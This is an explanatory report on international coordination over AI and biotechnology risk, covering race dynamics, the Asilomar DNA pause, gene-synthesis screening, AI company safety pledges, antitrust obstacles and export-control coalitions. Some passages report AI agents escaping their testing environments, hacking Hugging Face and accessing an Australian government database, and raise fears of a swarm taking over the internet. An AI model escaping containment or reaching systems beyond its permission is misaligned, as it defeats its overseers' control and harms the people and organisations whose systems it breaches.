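# International coordination on AI and biotechnology risk: coalitions, global institutions and shared incident disclosure

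## Why AI and biotechnology risks call for international coordination

International coordination on AI and biotechnology risk is an attempt by states and companies to agree on how they develop these technologies, so that one party's accident or misuse does not harm people elsewhere. It ranges from a telephone line between two governments to a treaty with inspectors. Until recently, diplomats paid little attention to AI. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments agree much less on whether these discussions should lead to international law.

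AI and biotechnology are both dual-use technologies, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as examples. Laboratory methods that help a scientist design a vaccine can also help someone else make a virus more dangerous, and an AI model that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief. A simple ban would therefore block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

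AI and biotechnology can also harm people in countries other than the one where the harm began. Infectious disease is the oldest example, and AI now provides others. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australian voters and regulators have little say over how OpenAI, a California company, builds and tests its models.

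### Forms of agreement

A coalition is a group of states, companies or both that adopts common rules without waiting for everyone to join. A multilateral institution is a standing body open to all or most states, such as the World Health Organization. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is also open to all, but it is much looser. It meets yearly, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as a platform for discussion.

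Agreements also differ in legal force. A binding agreement creates obligations in international law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes nuclear energy as the leading example, with commitments set out in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and checked by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has also bound its members since 1975, but it has no inspection system. A non-binding agreement relies on reputation and goodwill. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), for example, works through voluntary commitments and consensus, as IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes.

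### AI capability in late 2026

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now do software work that would take a skilled person several working days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

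AI is also speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at the developer Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that other kinds of work may not have gained as much.

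This doubling time is a problem for diplomacy. If it held through a two-year treaty negotiation, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold.

### Two developers, two games

Game theory shows why sensible parties can fail to be careful. Two developers, A and B, can each work carefully, which means more testing and delay, or work fast. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
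|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A and B each choose whether to go fast or take care. If B takes care, A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by taking care. If B goes fast, A gets 2 points by going fast and 1 by taking care. A therefore gets one more point by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if both had taken care.

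This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. A penalty would solve it if fines or lost sales took more than one point from a developer that worked fast, because careful work would then score higher in both columns. But someone has to detect the fast work and impose the penalty, and states have no higher authority to do this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the AI race in these terms and treats the lack of an enforcer as the basic barrier to cooperation.

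Now suppose a lone fast developer is likely to have an accident that hurts the developer too. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, and nothing else changes.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A is fast** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Against a careful rival, care now earns 3 and speed 2.5, so neither developer wants to switch to speed once both are careful. Against a fast rival, speed still earns 2 and care only 1, so mutual speed is also stable. The outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and speed is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. Care is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds, so a developer that is 60% sure its rival will be careful will still race, even though it would prefer that both be careful.

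Game theorists call this much more hopeful situation a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The developers may cooperate without penalties if they are assured that the others will too and have enough information to believe it. Enforcement would also work, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out. The paper adds that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, since each party can expect its rival to retaliate or reciprocate the next time they meet.

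### Which game describes AI

Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about the payoffs countries face from racing or cooperating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to the winner that it must be a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the others do too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

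In more detailed models, whether states race depends on how large the danger is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states consider the loss from catastrophe small compared with the prize, and especially when they are evenly matched, racing is the only stable outcome. As the perceived loss rises, the situation becomes a trust dilemma, and at very high values each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race. The outcome therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements as signs that concern is growing, but acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of the seven researchers work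 at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous endless racing is:

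- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and "pacing" (keeping level with safety) are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one worked example, the hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could settle on either racing or slowing down. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small loss is enough to deter a profit-maximising firm from slowing down first.

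Secrecy makes restraint harder. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new AI models for a time before release, pacing in the middle range lasts only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a big lead before anyone reacts. This is a reason to value openness about unreleased models even without penalties. Their analysis leaves out much that matters to governments, including any harm to the public that the firms do not bear themselves. Restraint would be easier to sustain if firms did bear that harm.

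### Fifty laboratories

When more actors are involved, the least careful ones matter most. Suppose 50 laboratories around the world handle dangerous pathogens, and each has an illustrative 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. If accidents are independent, the chance that all 50 get through the year safely is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one accident.

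If one laboratory spends heavily and eliminates its own risk, the total risk falls by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. The laboratory pays the full cost of a small benefit that everyone shares. Each laboratory is therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from the safety others pay for without contributing.

Suppose instead that 45 of the laboratories cut their risk to 0.1% and five do nothing. The yearly chance of an accident drops to about 9%, and the five account for more than half of the remaining risk. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. It is a strong reason for wide membership, and for helping poorly funded laboratories meet a standard instead of only punishing them for missing it. The argument is weaker for accidents that stay local, but an escaped virus that spreads between people does not stay local.

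### Nuclear material, AI and biotechnology

Nuclear agreements are the usual model for proposals on AI and biotechnology, but the three technologies differ in ways that affect what an agreement could control.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds it** | States and the operators they license | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese; anyone can download open models | Universities, companies and public laboratories in most countries |
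| **How visible the work is** | Large plants; enrichment leaves traces | Large data centers, but the work inside is hidden | Ordinary laboratories with ordinary equipment |
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | None as good; made-to-order DNA comes closest |
| **How easily it copies** | Not at all; each kilogram takes new production | A model is a file, and copies cost almost nothing | Organisms reproduce, and a genetic sequence is text |

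Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium enrichment from some distance because centrifuges scatter particles that instruments pick up. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI, where inspectors might have to examine code, chips or the models themselves. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they perhaps could not do their job without seeing much valuable research. Secrecy is already a problem in voluntary reviews. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

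AI development depends on advanced chips, which are scarce. White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Few others can spend on that scale, and US-led restrictions already keep the most advanced chips from China. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese models made major advances despite the restrictions and won users among American companies. Chip controls also cannot recall copies of an open model once its developer has published it.

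Biotechnology looks the hardest of the three to monitor, because the work is widespread and uses ordinary equipment. But states have had less reason to want biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, which made restraint easier, whereas military and economic competition would each drive AI development even if the other stopped. This comparison is its author's judgement and concerns arsenals, so it gives little reassurance about laboratory accidents or small groups. AI may also widen access to the necessary expertise.

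### The case for and against international rules

Supporters of international rules argue that no country can protect itself alone, because weak safeguards in one country endanger the others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a multilateral framework for AI risk with independent oversight (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries have urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

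The American government makes the fullest case against international coordination. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi. He objected partly because innovation could be lost, warning that the world might leave AI's potential unrealised, as it did with nuclear power for decades. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. In June, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, similarly called for seeing AI through "the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

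Another objection is that rules would help rivals. President Trump has said that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see Beijing's AI diplomacy itself as a threat. Kratsios also fears concentrated power, and said that central management in the name of safety raises the danger that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

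The argument about rivals is strongest against restraint by one country alone, which has a payoff of 1 in both tables. It applies to a mutual agreement to the extent that the other side could cheat undetected, which is a serious worry for AI. The argument about innovation is more fundamental because it concerns the payoffs themselves. In both tables, mutual care has a higher payoff than mutual speed. Someone who thinks serious accidents are unlikely and delay is harmful would reverse that ranking and see no reason to coordinate. The tables leave out concentration of power, which worries people on both sides. At the UN, French President Emmanuel Macron asked for public capacity to audit AI models so that countries need not depend on "a handful of private actors".

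The opponents still accept some rules. Kratsios favours a national framework and rules for particular sectors. Trump told APEC leaders in November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", but also that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. His government has also accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

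## Shared safety rules among companies and scientists

Companies and scientists sometimes regulate themselves by agreeing on safety rules that the law doesn't require. They may adopt a common standard, under which everyone keeps working but follows the same practices, such as testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before release. They may also agree to a moratorium, which halts some kind of work, usually until better safeguards exist. A company can also make a conditional promise, which binds it only once its rivals hold back too.

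A company that follows a common standard while its rivals ignore it pays some extra costs, but a company that halts work alone may lose its place in the market. Promising to halt only if its rivals also halt removes that danger, provided the company can tell whether they have stopped.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter did not ask scientists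 to postpone other experiments, but it urged caution with other animal DNA.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a graded standard. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as no sign emerged of the harm scientists had feared.

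Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. They had good reasons to, since few laboratories had mastered the technique and an academic who broke the pause could hardly publish the results. Once the guidelines were in place, NIH could also withhold funding.

Researchers did not always follow the NIH guidelines. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene and used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved for the purpose. The team said it had destroyed the material, and the breach became public within months.

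Asilomar also drew criticism because the organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and because the scientists were largely judging their own work. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of the experiments.

### Mirror life

A more recent warning concerns mirror organisms, which do not exist yet. Living things build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create them, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged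 that creating them would be safe. Some of the 38 had themselves been working towards mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that work.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Setting those limits is hard. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to stop that research. But some tools for making mirror molecules cheaply would also make a mirror organism easier to create.

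Observing this moratorium requires little sacrifice, since nobody has a mirror organism to sell. It is therefore weak evidence that companies would give up something profitable.

### Screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a common standard has governed much of their trade since 2009. In that year, several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members estimate that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. Under its protocol, a company handles an order in three steps:

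1. **Customer.** The company checks who the buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the DNA.
2. **Sequence.** Software compares the order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. **Follow-up.** If either check raises a concern, a trained person reviews the order and may ask the customer for an explanation. The company can then refuse the order and alert the authorities.

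Audits have found gaps in this screening.

Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can undercut the others. It also free-rides on public trust in the industry. One response is to make screening cheaper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024, offers free screening software.

Governments can also require screening. In 2024, the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version of this rule within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 still backed mandatory screening for federally funded institutions, with enforcement. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules for suppliers in December 2025. At the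 end of 2025, none of the three had a law requiring every supplier to screen.

### The Seoul commitments

AI developers adopted their broadest common standard at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Chinese, South Korean and Emirati firms. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

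METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. It faced no formal penalty because the commitments didn't include any.

Publishing a framework is much easier than following it when a valuable model is at stake. Each company sets its own limits and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt training if its safeguards fell short, partly because stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

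### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of confidence that others would follow.

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also said that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way it could verify, though the word "expected" leaves it room not to.

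The following month, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by July 29. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down and did not promise to use it. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and such knowledge is valuable in a trust dilemma.

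Amodei went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a swarm could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that a swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

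- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

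Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the day the essay appeared.

The White House favoured a looser arrangement. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally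 binding, but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and slower development of frontier AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

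Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules that would serve their own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also distrusts Amodei's position, since Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public. But Karpf is worried about the industry regulating itself, and he thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. Legislation would partly answer his objection because elected officials would set the rules, but it would not answer Sacks's, because large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones. Limiting the duties to the largest developers would help with Sacks's objection, as long as the rules also slowed the companies that proposed them.

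### Can companies restrain themselves?

The case for self-regulation holds only if there are few enough companies, others can see breaches, companies lose by breaking the rules, and competition law permits the arrangement.

Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and six companies are easier to bring together than the many thousands of laboratories that work with DNA. But even a small group needs a lot of trust. In the trust dilemma described earlier, being careful was the better choice only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Suppose a company needs all five of its rivals to hold back and gives each an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which is below two-thirds. With only two rivals, it would be 81%.

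All six signatories of the White House accord are American, so it does not cover Chinese developers, who have made major advances. The strongest argument for slowing down anyway is that the leaders can do so without everyone else's participation if they slow down by less than their lead. Amodei argues that developers can coordinate their pace without the United States losing its advantage. This works only while the lead lasts, and Anthropic itself warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

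Breaches are harder to detect in AI than they were in academic biology. Researchers in the 1970s wanted to publish their work, whereas an AI company can train a model for months and use it internally without telling anyone. Embedded evaluators are a reasonable response because someone with an employee's access could notice a training run the company had promised not to start. But they can check only companies that let them in, and an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to accuse it.

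The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them, and the gain from a stronger model can be very large. Amodei replies that companies also compete for staff and customers who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible for measures that require little sacrifice. It would probably not restrain a company that expected to win the market by racing. A large buyer can impose a stronger penalty, as the American government tried to do with DNA suppliers.

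### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. A pause could fall into this category because it is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop making new products.

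Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

| Design | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate decisions** | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
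| **Shared auditor** | Each developer has its own contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Medium, because one developer's failed test still holds back another's product |
| **Formal agreement** | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |

Firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on this would risk years of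 litigation and triple damages.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the public exchange of September 12 was part of an illegal deal to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", which they say gives paying customers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

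Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for one to start building confidence in one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such an exemption.

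This suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often used safety as a cover for rules that kept prices up or competitors out. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject an exemption, partly for that reason, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can review a planned arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it. Such guidance would most help modest cooperation, including common tests and sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Doubt about the law may already limit this work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only those already public, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such projects.

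American guidance would not settle the matter abroad. The European Union bans anticompetitive agreements under Article 101 of its founding treaty, and *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) applies that ban to cooperation among AI developers. Article 101 allows exceptions for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, provided that consumers share the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. A joint testing standard could meet those conditions much more easily than a halt by all the leading companies.

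Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross a dangerous threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The statute would also bind developers that never volunteered, but only those in its country's jurisdiction.

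## Coalitions of willing states

A country's laws apply only within its borders, so states that want wider rules may form a coalition. A coalition can start quickly because its founders do not have to persuade the most reluctant government first, but they must decide how to treat states that do not join.

| Type | What happens to outsiders | Why a state joins | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open pledge** | They lose nothing and can sign later | Reputation, and a say in what comes next | The Paris Call on AI |
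| **Club** | They miss benefits that members keep for one another, or pay a penalty | To get the benefits or escape the penalty | A proposed climate club |
| **Suppliers' group** | Members refuse to sell them certain goods, or attach conditions | Easier trade with members, and a say over what they control | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |

Unlike members of a club, who want outsiders to join, members of a suppliers' group may prefer that some states stay outside, because the group exists to keep dangerous goods away from those states.

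### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus set out the best-known theory of such clubs in a 2015 paper on climate change. He blamed the weakness of climate agreements on free riding. A club can overcome this, he argued, if it meets four conditions:

- Its members share something valuable, such as a stable climate.
- Each member gains from the arrangement even after paying its dues.
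- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves.
- No member wants to leave.

Members of Nordhaus's club would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply regardless of how much carbon a product's manufacture released, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. A small tariff tends to benefit the country that charges it, which makes the threat believable.

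Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without tariffs on non-members, any club that lasted did little more than its members would have done anyway. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in most regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff could not hold a large club together. A club that demands more of its members therefore needs a larger penalty for staying out. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and thought that governments would have to change trade law to make this realistic.

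The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Suppose a state that joins a coalition loses 10 through testing and delay and gains 2 in greater safety. Joining would leave it 8 worse off, so it stays out. But if the members cut outsiders off from markets or technology worth more than 8 to the state, staying out becomes the greater loss, so it joins.

So far the example counts only one state's effort, which makes joining look like a bad deal that the members force on the state. Suppose there are nine such states, and each member's effort is worth 2 to each of the nine, including any that stay out. If everyone joins, each state receives 18 and gives up 10, for a gain of 8. Without a penalty, a state that left would still receive 16 from the other eight and give up nothing, so every state would be tempted to leave. With a penalty of 12, a state that left would keep only 4, which is less than the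 8 it gains as a member, so it stays.

The size of the club also matters. If each member's market is worth 1.5 to an outsider, eight members can impose the full loss of 12. Five members can impose a loss of only 7.5, which is less than 8, so no other state joins. A sixth member raises the loss to 9, which gives the remaining three states a reason to join. Real states differ in size, so a club that includes the largest economies needs far fewer members to reach this point.

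### Three groups in arms control

States have run such coalitions against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for about fifty years. These coalitions have relied mostly on controlling supply, and less on penalties than Nordhaus proposed.

**The Nuclear Suppliers Group.** In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The group now has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Its members keep a common list of nuclear goods and sell them only under IAEA inspection. Since 1992, they have also required most buyers to open all their nuclear material to inspectors, not just what they buy from members. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through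 its own export laws.

In 1978, soon after the members had agreed on their guidelines, France backed out of a contract to build Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. This was a success for restraint among suppliers, though American pressure on France probably mattered more than the guidelines did. The cancellation only delayed Pakistan, which enriched uranium instead and bought many of the parts from European companies. The group's clearest failure came in 2008, when the United States persuaded the other members to exempt India from the full-inspection rule, even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1974 nuclear test was the reason the group existed.

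**The Australia Group** consists of 42 countries and the European Union, which control exports of the same chemicals, pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. Australia brought the first 15 countries together in 1985 because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients from Western companies. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, and a member that later receives the same order is expected to consult the one that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to get the goods from another member.

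The group's main success is that many non-members have copied its lists. Companies in the gene synthesis consortium also draw on its list of pathogens when they screen DNA orders. This is evidence that the group has spread common rules, but it is harder to show that those rules stopped anyone from building weapons. An early failure involved West Germany, a founding member. The German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The German government at first dismissed American warnings about the plant, and it tightened its export laws only after the scandal broke.

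The United States and ten other countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop weapons shipments in transit. More than 100 states now endorse it. It has no treaty or secretariat and gives states no new legal powers. Each state promises to use its existing laws to search suspicious ships in its own waters or under its own flag. The United States also has separate agreements with countries that register many of the world's ships, such as Panama and Liberia, to get permission to board those ships quickly.

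In October 2003, the German owner of the ship *BBC China* diverted it to Italy at the request of the German and American governments. Officials there found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes two months later. Supporters often credit the initiative, but some American officials have said the operation was already under way without it, and Libya was already negotiating. The initiative has done less well where a state whose help it needed stayed out. China has never endorsed it. Leaked American cables show that in 2007 the United States asked China to stop North Korean missile parts from passing through Beijing's airport to Iran, and complained that earlier shipments had got through.

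Suppliers' groups control physical goods, which have to leave a factory and cross a border. Advanced chips fit this pattern, but AI models, which are files, do not. A suppliers' group for AI could therefore slow the training of new models in other countries but do little about models that had already spread.

### A coalition led by the United States

The United States has more frontier AI developers than any other country and strong influence over who can buy advanced chips, so a club it led would have critical mass from the start. Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition on June 17, 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. President Trump, Macron and about a dozen technology executives were there. In *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Constantin (2026) reports that the two men wanted the coalition to shape international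 rules and standards for AI, and that Canada supported them. The account comes from two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously.

Reports differ on the position of Altman, the head of OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) includes him among those who called for the coalition, but Constantin reports that he proposed an international forum for testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

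In July, the three executives each published a plan for regulating AI. They agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed on Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). An American-led coalition would suit their companies, because allied countries would adopt rules that American developers had helped to write. The rules therefore need close scrutiny, but the coalition could still be a good idea.

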